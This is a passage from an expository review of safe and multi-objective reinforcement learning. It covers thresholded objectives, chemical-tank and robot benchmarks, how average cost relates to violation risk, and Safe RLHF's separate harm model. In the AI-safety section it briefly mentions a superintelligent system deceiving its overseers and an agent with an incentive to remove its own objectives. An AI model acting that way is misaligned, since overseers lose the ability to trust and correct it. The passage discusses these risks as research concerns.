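The 11 squares in the first two rows are the error states themselves, so both policies are feasible. The maximum-value policy adds two squares beside the dangerous edges, and from these it follows the edge to the nearer goal. The minimum-risk policy makes the opposite mistake by heading for the far corner from the square diagonally next to the nearer goal. The policy from the search goes to the nearer goal from that square but avoids the two long walks along the edge.

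The program settled on this policy although no theorem guaranteed convergence, and it found the same policy when it learned from the discounted risk. But the test was easy because the search starts from the minimum-risk policy, whose mean value was already within 4% of the maximum of 0.46. Geibel and Wysotzki also did not calculate the best feasible policy, so the experiment shows that the search found a feasible compromise, but not that it found the best one.

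### Keeping the objectives apart

The search still chooses actions by a weighted sum, and no weighted sum selects DI, the best deterministic policy in Space Traders that meets the requirement. Other learners never add the objectives together. Many of them use thresholded lexicographic ordering, which goes back to the 1998 paper about the donkey. The user ranks the objectives and gives each one except the last a threshold, beyond which further improvement doesn't count. Suppose success comes first, with a threshold τ, and speed comes second. A policy with success u₁ and speed u₂ is better than one with v₁ and v₂ if

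min(u₁, τ) > min(v₁, τ), or if these are equal and u₂ > v₂.

With τ = 0.88, II and DI both count as 0.88 on success, while TI counts as only 0.85. Applied to whole policies, the rule picks DI because it is faster than II. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, value the rule because it is easy to state. A traveller who has to arrive within 30 minutes can specify that limit without deciding how much money a minute is worth.

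A threshold raises a question that does not arise with a weighted sum, which is whether it applies to the average or to each episode. Let R be the vector of total rewards in one episode and u the user's utility function, which turns a vector into a number. The two criteria are

scalarised expected return: u(E[R])

expected scalarised return: E[u(R)].

The utility of the average return equals the average utility of the returns when the utility is a weighted sum. With other utilities, maximising one can lead to a different policy from maximising the other. Ding and colleagues give the example of a commuter who drives because it is faster on average and accepts a rare bad day. A patient who weighs a cure against side effects will have the treatment once, so only the outcome of that treatment matters.

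Each Space Traders mission scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Applying the 0.88 threshold to each mission would therefore require every mission to succeed, which only policy II achieves. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020), which introduced Space Traders, therefore applies the threshold to the average over missions. A risk limit is the same type of requirement, because a probability describes many missions rather than one.

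### The case for separate objectives in AI safety

Some researchers want separate objectives for broader reasons. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, observe that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for AI all require decisions that balance several conflicting factors.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) expanded the argument in reply to four researchers who held that maximising a single reward could produce general intelligence. The four had imagined an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles, which might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues pointed out that this closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

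The reply claims several practical advantages for separate objectives. When people's priorities change, an agent that has learned policies for many trade-offs can switch to another one without retraining. After an accident, separate values can help explain what went wrong, as with the household robot's broken vase. An agent can also notice that a trade-off is unfamiliar. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, a controller that has never weighed an animal's safety against production could ask a human or shut down. The reply proposes a cycle in which the agent learns a set of policies, someone selects one, and an overseer reviews the results and adjusts the selection, the training or the objectives.

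Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert add in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that each objective can limit the harm from maximising another. An agent that maximises only happiness might lock people in a comfortable cage, but a second objective for autonomy would penalise that.

A reader of their essay asked whether this is just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective, since a function of several values is still one number. It is if the utility applies to each episode, because a program can score the finished episode and use the score as its reward. But Subramani and colleagues proved that no scoring of single episodes can express a limit on an average. The same reader said that keeping the values separate still has advantages, because a person can inspect them and change how the agent combines them while it is running.

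The advocates also acknowledge several problems. Smith and colleagues are not sure that more objectives make an agent easier to predict, since the number of ways to combine them grows exponentially. They have no general way to put objectives on comparable scales, and they worry that an agent with strongly conflicting objectives might have an incentive to remove some of them. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), most existing work considers only two to four objectives, whereas one psychological theory lists ten basic human values. The 2021 reply acknowledges that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers, and that separate objectives would not necessarily make it manageable.

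Inspection and adjustment help a system's overseers, provided its value estimates are accurate and it follows the trade-off they selected. Small problems are good for testing whether it does.

### A strict order of priorities

The most favourable result comes from a learner with no thresholds for acceptable risk, described by Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021) in *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers*. It first maximises the probability of safety. Among the safest policies, it then maximises the probability of completing the task, and only after that the ordinary reward.

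Their robot moves on a five-by-six grid, where 20% of moves go sideways. It must never spend two consecutive steps on one marked square. Its task is to reach the right-hand side, stay there and keep returning to one location. It can get there through the marked square, where a sideways move leaves it stuck for a second step, or through a gap between squares that trap it permanently.

| Route | Probability of safety | Probability of completing the task | Probability of both |
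|---|---|---|---|
| Through the marked square | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Through the gap | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A learner with the single objective "stay safe and complete the task" prefers the marked square and breaks the safety rule one time in five. When safety is the first priority, the robot takes the gap. The program learned this in about 131,000 episodes. Once the robot reached the rewarded square, it collected a return of about 85 out of a maximum of 88.

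Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges to a policy that maximises the two probabilities in this order and comes close to the best reward, if certain parameters are small enough. The proof works because a policy is as safe as possible exactly when, in every state, it takes only actions that allow the highest probability of safety from there. The learner can therefore assemble a safest policy one state at a time, without considering what it would have done elsewhere in the grid.

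This approach has the same drawback as a very large penalty. In the example, the user gives up more than a third of the completed tasks to remove a 20% risk. A user who could tolerate a 10% risk cannot specify this. In Space Traders, the same ordering would select II.

### Why a local threshold picks the wrong route

When the risk limit is above the minimum possible risk, the right action in one state depends on the actions chosen in others. Thresholded Q-learning does not account for this, because it keeps a separate Q-value for each objective and applies the ordering to the actions within each state. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley worked out what it does in Space Traders when its estimates are perfect.

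When the ship is at planet B, it has not yet earned any reward for success, whichever route it took from A. Teleporting from B succeeds with probability 0.85, below the threshold of 0.88. The other two routes meet the threshold, and the direct route, which succeeds with probability 0.9, is the faster of the two, so the learner always takes it from B.

That decision limits what the learner can do at A. Going direct on both legs succeeds with probability 0.81, and teleporting from A and then going direct succeeds with probability 0.765. Only the slow indirect route from A meets the threshold, at 0.9. The learner ends up with ID, which succeeds as often as DI but takes 19.9 units of time instead of 14.5. If a policy is optimal for a weighted sum with positive weights, no other policy can match it on one objective and beat it on the other, because the other policy would then have a higher score.

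Here the mistake only adds time, but the same rule can also make the learner violate the requirement. If the indirect route from A is closed, DI still meets the requirement, but the learner still goes direct from B, and its best option from A is then to go direct as well. Its success probability is 0.81, which is below the requirement even though every estimate is correct.

Vamplew and colleagues trace the problem to a 2007 report on planning by Bryce and colleagues. In their example, an action with a cost of 1 leads to branch 1 with probability 0.2 and to branch 2 with probability 0.8. The user wants the lowest-cost plan that succeeds with probability at least 0.6.

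| Branch | Option | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful | 50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Cheap | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Careful | 30 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Cheap | 0 | 0.00 |

If each branch has to reach 0.6 by itself, the plan must be careful in both, at an average cost of 35. But branch 1 is rare, so a plan that takes the low-cost option there and is careful in branch 2 still succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7, at an average cost of 27. To find this plan, the learner needs information in branch 1 that a record of the current episode does not contain: how likely branch 2 is and what the learner would do there.

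Li and Czarnecki had already applied a thresholded learner to city driving in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and warned that the method suits only problems that tolerate small local imperfections. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley expect the troublesome combination of random transitions, a threshold and an average over episodes to occur in AI safety problems.

### Twenty trials of each method

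Ding and colleagues tested whether learners behave as this analysis predicts and whether changes to the method help. They trained each version 20 times for 20,000 episodes and recorded the final policy. In one set of trials the learning rate stayed at 0.01, and in the other it fell steadily to zero. The column for overly risky policies counts final policies with a success probability below 0.88.

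| Method | Ended at DI, constant rate | Too risky, constant rate | Ended at DI, decaying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded Q-learning | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Redesigned reward | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Global statistics | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Choice among whole policies | 14 | 3 | 20 |

Thresholded Q-learning chose ID, the wrong answer, in 13 trials with the constant rate and in all 20 with the decaying rate. Removing the noise made its choice more consistent, so an engineer who judged the training only by its stability would have preferred the decaying rate.

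The redesigned reward subtracts 1 from the success objective whenever a ship is lost, which changes the threshold to 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. When the learner chooses an action, it takes into account the total success reward it expects to have received so far. If it goes direct from A, it arrives at B with a total of −0.1, which now reflects the risk it took at A. Going direct again would bring the total to −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7, which is below 0.76, so it takes the indirect route.

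Whether this repair works depends on the layout of the problem. Ding and colleagues added a state on the direct route from A, which delayed the loss of a ship by one step. The total at B then no longer reflected the risk, and none of the 20 trials ended at DI.

The method with global statistics estimates how often missions reach each state and what happens in missions that do not. At B, it can then evaluate each action by its effect on the average over all missions. It appeared to solve the original problem but often failed when Ding and colleagues exchanged the travel times of the two legs, which made ID the best policy. It still chose DI in 15 trials with the constant rate and in all 20 with the decaying one.

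The statistics include exploratory missions, some of which never reach B. If only 95% of missions reach B, the direct route from B appears to succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the learner rejects it. This error favours the indirect route from B, which is correct in the original problem. Without the second version, 20 correct results out of 20 would have looked like strong evidence for the method.

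The last method removes local choices. Before each mission the learner picks one of the nine deterministic policies and follows it to the end, so it only has to estimate nine pairs of values. With a decaying rate it is always right, but the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Geibel and Wysotzki's small grid has 23 squares in which the robot must choose among four actions, which gives about 70 trillion policies.

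### Noise at the threshold

Choosing among whole policies prevents errors caused by local choices, but the learner still missed DI in six of 20 trials with the constant learning rate. Ding and colleagues attribute this to noisy estimates. With a threshold, a small error can make a forbidden policy look acceptable, whereas with a single reward it usually leads the learner to an action that is almost as good.

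A rough calculation shows how easily this happens. An estimate with a constant learning rate α is a running average that never stops fluctuating. For outcomes that are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is

√(αp(1 − p) / (2 − α)).

For DI, with p = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.021, and the threshold of 0.88 is only 0.02 below the true probability. The estimate for DI is therefore below the threshold about one sixth of the time. TI and IT both succeed with probability 0.85, but the estimate for each is above the threshold about one eighth of the time. When that happens, the learner prefers them to DI because they are faster. If the estimates fluctuate independently, the learner should have the right policy a little under two thirds of the time, which is close to the 14 trials out of 20.

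In one run, even DD, whose true success probability is 0.81, twice had enough lucky missions in a row to push its estimate above the threshold. A decaying learning rate prevents this late in training because each new mission changes the estimate less, but policies closer to the threshold still take more missions to classify. Ding and colleagues expect noise to be a greater problem for neural networks, whose approximations add further errors.

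### Adjusting the whole policy

Ding and colleagues recommend trying policy-gradient methods, which adjust the numbers that define a policy to improve its average result. These methods avoid the problem of local choices because they evaluate the policy as a whole.

Tercan and Prabhu tested such a method on small mazes in which thresholded Q-learning fails for another reason. In one maze, the robot's first priority is to reach a goal, which gives the only reward for that objective, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. With discounting, only the final move into the goal has a value as high as the threshold. Everywhere else the first priority counts as unmet, so the robot ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, the robot could always reach the goal later, so every move has the full value and the robot has no reason ever to go there.

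Their alternative improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold. It changes the direction of each adjustment so that, for small enough steps, the higher priorities do not get worse. It found a policy with a 90% success rate in four of ten training runs on a maze of this type. On another maze, where avoiding bad tiles came first, it did so in seven of ten runs. The method can therefore solve problems on which thresholded Q-learning fails, but a designer can't rely on any one run, even in a maze with a known solution.

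Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that methods of this kind need thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. By default, their method allows no loss on a higher-priority objective, and it regularly trains on only the most important objectives so that learning does not stall. They prove that it converges under smoothness and step-size conditions, but possibly only to a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve even though a much better one may exist.

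### Rewards after deployment

A requirement on each episode can also depend on what has already happened in that episode. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out that a policy that uses past rewards to choose its actions still needs its reward signal after training, unlike an ordinary policy. Earlier work had overlooked this practical consequence.

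In their example, an agent makes two moves and receives two kinds of reward. The first move gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. For the second move, it can choose either (4, 0) or (0, 4). Its utility is the smaller of the two totals, so the best policy balances them in every episode.

An agent that sees the first reward chooses the opposite one, ends with (4, 4) and always has a utility of 4. An agent that cannot see it chooses the same one half the time and ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which has a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2. If the agent tosses a coin for the second move, its average totals are (4, 4), and its score also depends on the criterion. It scores 4 when the utility applies to the average totals but only 2 when it applies to each episode.

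In a video game, the reward remains available after training, but a robot may lose access to it. The robot may have learned with thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment that its owner cannot install everywhere, and installed equipment can fail. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards, but in this example it would predict the average, (2, 2), after every first move, so the agent would still have to guess the actual reward.

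They therefore add a different first move that always leads to a total of (3, 3). With real rewards, the agent should ignore this move because it can get 4. With predicted rewards, the agent should take the move because 3 is better than an average of 2. If the real rewards will be missing after deployment, the designer should train the agent on the predicted ones from the start.

Geibel and Wysotzki's cost signal avoids this difficulty. An episode ends at the first error, so the accumulated cost is zero while the system is running, and the system doesn't need to measure it. Under Geibel's battery limit, however, the right action can depend on the energy already used, so the deployed robot needs an energy meter. Its safety then depends on the meter's accuracy as well as on the policy.

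## Experiments on simulated plants and robots

Experimenters can calculate a policy's risk exactly in the grids and Space Traders. A chemical plant or a walking robot has continuous states, so experimenters estimate the risk by running the trained controller many times and counting the failures.

### The feed tank

The main experiment in Geibel and Wysotzki's 2005 paper concerns a tank that feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances. Two streams enter the tank at rates that vary randomly, and the controller sets only the outflow, choosing from 21 values between 0.55 and 1.05. The column works best with a steady flow of 0.8, so the reward for each step is −(outflow − 0.8)². Each episode lasts 16 steps and starts with the tank level at 0.4. If the level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75, the system enters an error state.

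In the simpler version of the problem, only the level matters, and it follows a linear rule:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + 0.1 × (inflow − outflow).

The average inflow is 1.8 in the first two steps, falls to 0.2 later in the episode and rises to 1.2 at the end. If every inflow equalled its average and the outflow stayed at 0.8, the level would climb to 0.74 after four steps, just below the upper limit, and later sink to 0.32. The inflows have a standard deviation of 0.05 and are strongly correlated, so a run that starts with above-average inflow tends to stay above average. These figures imply about a 30% probability that the level exceeds 0.75 after four steps. To reduce this risk, the controller must let out more than 0.8 early on, which lowers its reward.

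Li, Wendt and colleagues had solved this version in 2002 with nonlinear programming, an optimisation technique that here relied on the linear rule and on normally distributed inflows. Their solution is open-loop, meaning it fixes all 16 outflows in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki trained both an open-loop controller and a closed-loop one, which receives the time and the current level before setting each outflow.

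The open-loop controller's state consists of the time and all its earlier outflows, of which there are 15 by the last step. The controller does not observe the tank's level, but the earlier outflows give some information about it, since a tank that has let out little is probably full.

For each controller and each risk limit, Geibel and Wysotzki repeated the learning 10 times and tested each result in 1,000 runs. The table gives the total squared deviation from 0.8 over an episode (lower is better), with the standard deviation across the 10 learned controllers in brackets.

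| Controller | Risk limit 0.2 (p = 0.8) | Risk limit 0.1 (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Wendt and colleagues, open-loop | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, closed-loop | 0.00758 (0.00190) | 0.02 (0.00484) |
| Learned, open-loop | 0.0104 (0.000302) | 0.0622 (0.0047) |

Here p is the required probability of staying within the level limits for the whole episode. A total of 0.02 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.035 per step.

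The closed-loop controller deviated 38% less than the 2002 solution at the looser limit and 59% less at the stricter one. However, it could react to the actual level, while the 2002 solution was a fixed plan, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of feedback. The learned open-loop controller, which is the fairer comparison, deviated 15% less than the 2002 solution at the looser limit but 29% more at the stricter one.

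The comparison lists each controller's deviation but not its measured risk. Slightly exceeding the risk limit would reduce a controller's deviation, and 1,000 test runs would not reliably reveal such a small excess. The results are good evidence that the method finds useful controllers for this tank, but weaker evidence that each controller met its risk limit.

The closed-loop controller's state was also incomplete, because it contained only the time and the current level. The inflows are correlated, so the recent rise or fall of the level helps to predict the next inflow. When Geibel and Wysotzki added the two previous levels to the state, the combined score of value and risk improved for most values of the weight ξ. They expected the full history to help further, but a larger input makes the network harder to train.

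### Why a low variance did not mean a low risk

For the tank, Geibel and Wysotzki also tried a risk-sensitive method that Neuneier and Mihatsch had published in 1999. The method has a parameter κ between −1 and 1 that makes the learner seek or avoid variable returns. Whatever the value of κ, the learner arrived at the same policy, an outflow of 0.8 at every step.

That policy has a return of exactly 0 in every episode. No policy can do better, because the reward is never positive. Its worst return is therefore the best possible return, and its variance is zero. Penalizing variance cannot make another policy score higher, even though the tank leaves its permitted range in more than 30% of episodes under this one.

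The method fails because the reward depends only on the outflow. An overflow ends the episode but carries no penalty, since Geibel and Wysotzki give error states a value of zero. If each overflow received a large penalty, the returns would vary and κ would affect the result, but the designer would again have to choose the penalty.

### The lowest risk the program could find

The full version of the problem also limits the concentrations of the two substances, to between 0.1 and 0.4 for substance 1 and between 0.6 and 0.9 for substance 2. The controller can influence them only indirectly, and the system is nonlinear because the same inflow changes the concentrations more when the tank is nearly empty. The inflow concentrations also no longer follow a normal distribution. At the start of each run, a random draw shifts their average profile up or down by 0.04, as might happen if the upstream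 plants worked differently from day to day.

The 2002 technique relied on a linear system and normal distributions, so this version shows the main advantage of learning, which is that it needs only simulated runs. The program again found policies ranging from cautious ones with large deviations to riskier ones with smaller deviations, but the lowest risk it found was 0.062.

Suppose the owner of the plant accepts a risk of at most 0.05. The program estimates a risk of 0.062 even for its safest policy, so it treats the limit as probably out of reach. This is correct if the random inflows make a lower risk impossible for any controller. A lower risk may instead require a controller with more information, such as the inflow rates. Geibel and Wysotzki assumed that such extra variables would help. Or a better policy may exist for the same information, but the network did not learn it. The method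 cannot distinguish these cases because it only estimates the risk of the policy it has found. Apart from sampling error, this estimate is an upper bound on the lowest possible risk. Showing that no policy can reach 0.05 would require a lower bound, which testing learned policies cannot provide.

Results on the simpler tank give a reason to doubt such minimums. The safest open-loop controllers had an average risk of 0.01 of leaving the limits, while Li, Wendt and colleagues had reported a risk of 0.001 for their fixed plan. Calculating from the inflow figures, a plan that lets out 1.05 for four steps, 0.65 for two, 0.55 for eight, and then 0.7 and 1.05 has a risk below 0.003. All of these outflows were available to the learner, so its lowest risk was several times higher than necessary. For the version with concentrations, nobody had a solution to compare with.

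### From one tank to shared benchmarks

Later work mostly uses larger neural networks and simulated robots, and researchers compare their algorithms on shared sets of tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an influential early set. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Safety Gym's designers Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 18 tasks, each with a reward for performance and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

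Ray and colleagues proposed three measures: the reward of the final policy, whether its cost meets the limit, and the average cost over all of training. They included the third because a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not prevent accidents during training. They expected robots and other systems to train increasingly in the real world, where those accidents would matter.

They also discussed the objection that constraints don't remove the risk of design mistakes, since a designer can misspecify the cost function as easily as the reward. They replied that designers can also learn cost functions from human data, and that a separate cost is easier to reuse. A robot that assembles a different product needs a new reward, but "do not physically strike a human" still applies.

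Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor, is now the most widely used benchmark of this type. Its usual requirement is an average cost of at most 25 per episode. In November 2026, *SGPC* (2026) still used 25 as the default on eight of its tasks, and also tested limits of 15 and 5. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the benchmark as designed around budgets for expected total cost, and compares rewards only among the methods that meet the limit.

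### How well current methods keep to the limit

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a large comparison of methods on *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs on graphics processors and is up to 200 times faster than comparable earlier ones. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one, a robot moves between goals while avoiding hazards, and in another, a humanoid has to walk below a speed limit. Each method trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds, meaning ten runs that differ only in their random numbers. Each final policy is scored by its average over 128 test episodes and counts as safe if its average cost is below 25.

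Most of the methods build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard way of training neural-network policies that limits how much each update can change the policy. The last column of the table gives the number of tasks on which a method earned the highest reward among those that met the limit.

| Method | How it treats the cost | Tasks within the limit, of 24 | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
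| PPO | ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPO-PID | adjusts the multiplier with extra damping | 19 | 1 |
| Sauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | raises a penalty after violations | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | restricts each policy update | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | alternates between reward and cost | 14 | 3 |

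PPOCost uses the plain weighted sum with a fixed weight of 1 on the cost. In the task with goals and hazards, its average cost was 10.2 at the first level, 50.2 at the second and 87.5 at the third. The same penalty was therefore too strict for the easiest level and much too weak for the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian changes the penalty during training, and its costs at the three levels were 24.9, 7.3 and 18.8.

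PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit more often than any other method, but sometimes by achieving very little. At the hardest level of one task, where a six-legged robot must walk while keeping four of its feet off the floor, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 1.4 and a reward of 0.0. PPO, which ignores the cost, met the limit on three tasks only because the limit was loose enough for a policy trained purely on reward.

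Many results lie so close to the limit that the label "safe" depends on noise. This is expected, because a learner that can get more reward by taking risks will use its whole budget. At the easiest level of the goal task, PPO-Lagrangian passed with a cost of 24.9 and FOCOPS failed with 25.1. Tomilin and colleagues measured how much scores vary between seeds. With ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5% either side of the average on the easiest tasks, which would be more than 1 for a cost of 25, and about 30% on the hardest. With three seeds, a common number in this field, it extends 40% on average. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval looked narrower with three seeds than with 20.

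*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tested PPO-Lagrangian on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 20. The method's costs ranged from 18.50 to 20.78, slightly exceeding the limit on two tasks. On the two hardest tasks, every method's reward fell almost to zero.

The evidence is weaker for robots that rely on cameras. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the sensor readings with images, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, even without a safety limit. On the other three, the robots earned less reward and had more trouble keeping to the limit.

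### Violations during training

The final cost does not show how much damage a robot would have done while learning. Tomilin and colleagues therefore calculate how far the cost exceeded the limit of 25, on average, throughout training, counting periods below the limit as zero, and divide the result by 25. A score of 0 means the policy never exceeded the limit in the evaluations, and a score of 0.5 means an average excess of 12.5.

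They report this measure for four methods at the easiest level. On the walking task with a speed limit, all four met the limit at the end of training, but three had broken it earlier. P3O's average excess was more than 25, so its cost was often more than twice the limit. The fourth method, FOCOPS, stayed below the limit but barely learned to walk.

P3O also learned faster than the two methods with a Lagrange multiplier on five of the eight tasks, but it exceeded the limit the most on every task but one. PPO-PID, whose damping is meant to stop the multiplier from overshooting, exceeded the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method exceeded it. On two navigation tasks, every method exceeded the limit noticeably, because the robot had to learn which behaviour was unsafe before it could avoid it. An engineer training a real robot would therefore rank the methods differently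 from one who cared only about the final policy.

### Driving rules in temporal logic

A cost per unsafe step cannot easily express a rule about the order of events, such as stopping at a red light until it turns green. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write such rules in linear temporal logic and convert them into costs. An automaton for each rule issues a cost when the car breaks that rule, and more serious violations have larger weights. PPO then maximises the reward minus these costs, each multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier.

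The experiments tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with three seeds and 100,000 training steps. One version had a strict cost limit of 0.02 and the other a looser limit of 0.1. The table gives averages over the seeds, with standard deviations in brackets for the collision rate.

| Learner | Cost limit | Cost reached | Collision rate | Number of collisions | Share of route completed |
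|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | – | 0.262 (0.115) | 8.0 | 0.013 |
| With logic, strict | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.143 (0.110) | 154.3 | 0.077 |
| With logic, looser | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.170 (0.148) | 10.0 | 0.236 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the strict version reduced the collision rate by 45% compared with PPO. But the difference of 0.119 is only about one standard deviation, and three seeds are too few to establish an improvement of that size. Despite its lower collision rate, the strict version had more collisions than PPO, about 154 compared with 8. The looser version did better overall, since it completed much more of the route and its number of collisions was close to PPO's.

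The strict version also exceeded its cost limit of 0.02, with a cost of 0.25. Writing the rules in a precise logic did not make the car obey them. The logic determines exactly which episodes break a rule, but the learner still trades violations against reward.

In the second environment, a robot moves between coloured zones in a prescribed order. Plain PPO hit the wall in 3.7% of cases, and the two versions with logic in 4.3% and 4.7%, so the method did not reduce wall hits. However, avoiding the wall was only one part of the task, and the logic was meant mainly for the rules about order.

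Zhang and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem, which bounds how far, on average, the policy and the multiplier are from a point where further small updates would leave them unchanged. The bound allows for the noise and bias in PPO's updates, but it contains a term of the same order as the largest possible violation of the limit, and this term does not shrink with longer training. The theorem therefore does not show that the trained car meets its cost limit, which agrees with the result for the strict version.

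### What an average cost says about the chance of a violation

A robot may meet its limit exactly and still violate the safety requirement in almost every episode. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, each unsafe step counts as 1, and the limit is 25. The three robots in the next table all pass with the same score.

| Behaviour | Average cost | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unsafe steps in every episode | 20 | 100% |
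| 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of 5, otherwise none | 20 | 20% |
| 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 50, otherwise none | 20 | 2% |

Let C be the number of unsafe steps in an episode of H steps, and let q be the probability that an episode contains at least one. The average of C is never below q, as in the comparison of constraints by Wachi and colleagues. Since no episode can cost more than H, the average also has an upper limit:

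q ≤ E[C] ≤ Hq.

The first inequality limits the probability of a violation only if the average cost is below 1. An average of 0.05 means that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation, but an average of 20 could mean that every episode contains one. The second inequality gives a lower bound on the probability, which is 20/1,000, or 2%, for an average of 20.

A designer could set a very low cost limit to keep the probability of a violation low, but this may reject good policies. A robot that spends 100 steps in a hazard in 1% of its episodes, and none in the rest, has an average cost of 1. It would fail a limit of 0.05, although its probability of a violation is well below 5%.

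Some benchmarks also use costs smaller than 1, for which even the upper bound fails. In parts of *CRAX*, the cost grows with how far the robot enters a hazard, so a robot that lightly touches the edge in every episode could have an average cost of 0.1 and a violation probability of 100%. The feed tank has none of these problems, because each episode ends at the first violation, which has a cost of exactly 1.

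Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (*SB-TRPO*, 2025) report both numbers for the same policies. They argue that a positive cost limit makes no sense when any violation is catastrophic, so they set the limit to 0 and also report the share of episodes without a violation. They trained each method with five seeds on difficult Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

| Method and task | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
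|---|---|---|
| CUP, one-legged robot with a speed limit | 0.43 | 72% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, car driving in a circle | 22 | 86% |
| SB-TRPO, simple robot moving to goals | 18 | 68% |

The car's average cost is about 50 times that of the one-legged robot, but a smaller share of its episodes contains a violation, so its violations must be rarer and longer. This shows that the average cost can rank policies in the wrong order, but not that one method is safer than the other, because the tasks are different. The average cost in the third row is within the usual limit of 25, yet nearly a third of the episodes contain a violation.

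Wagner and colleagues' own method, SB-TRPO, aims in each update for 75% of the largest reduction in cost that a small step could achieve, and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. They prove that an idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost in problems with finitely many states, but the version they tested uses approximations. The tested version had no violations in 99% of episodes on the circle task and in 66% to 79% on the four tasks that involve reaching goals or pushing objects. Some other methods were safer on those four tasks, but mostly with negative rewards, because their robots avoided the task. No method came close to perfect safety on those four. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to infrequent cost signals and noisy updates, and they recommend additional safeguards when a robot is in use.

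Another experiment raised the cost limit from 0 to 15, which is still stricter than the usual 25. On a swimming task with a speed limit, the share of episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 0.1% under constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method designed to keep every update within the limit. CPO therefore gained almost no reward from violation-free episodes. The higher cost limit allowed some speeding on average, and the policy exceeded the speed limit in nearly every episode.

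The share of safe episodes is an average over training runs. For PPO-Lagrangian on the one-legged robot, it was 58%, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points across seeds. This spread means that some of the five policies were safe in almost every episode and others in almost none. An engineer who trains one policy with the same settings could get either kind, so the 58% is a poor estimate of how often that policy will be safe.

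## Language models trained on separate helpfulness and harm scores

The language model behind a chatbot is also a policy. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one answer to a user's prompt. Nobody can write a formula for a harmful answer, so developers train additional neural networks to score answers as people would. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers fine-tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

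With a single score, annotators have to weigh helpfulness against harm in every comparison. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Fine-tuning then maximises the average helpfulness score and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average harm score below a limit, much as PPO-Lagrangian does for robots.

### Two scores from human comparisons

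The annotators first label each answer harmful if it poses a risk in any of 14 categories. They then rank two answers by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

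The helpfulness model R gives a number to each answer y to a prompt x. Training adjusts these numbers so that the probability that a person prefers y to another answer y′ is

σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of about 0.88. The cost model C works the same way, except that the more harmful answer gets the higher score. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so Dai and colleagues also train C on the labels, which pushes the scores of harmful answers above 0 and those of harmless answers below 0.

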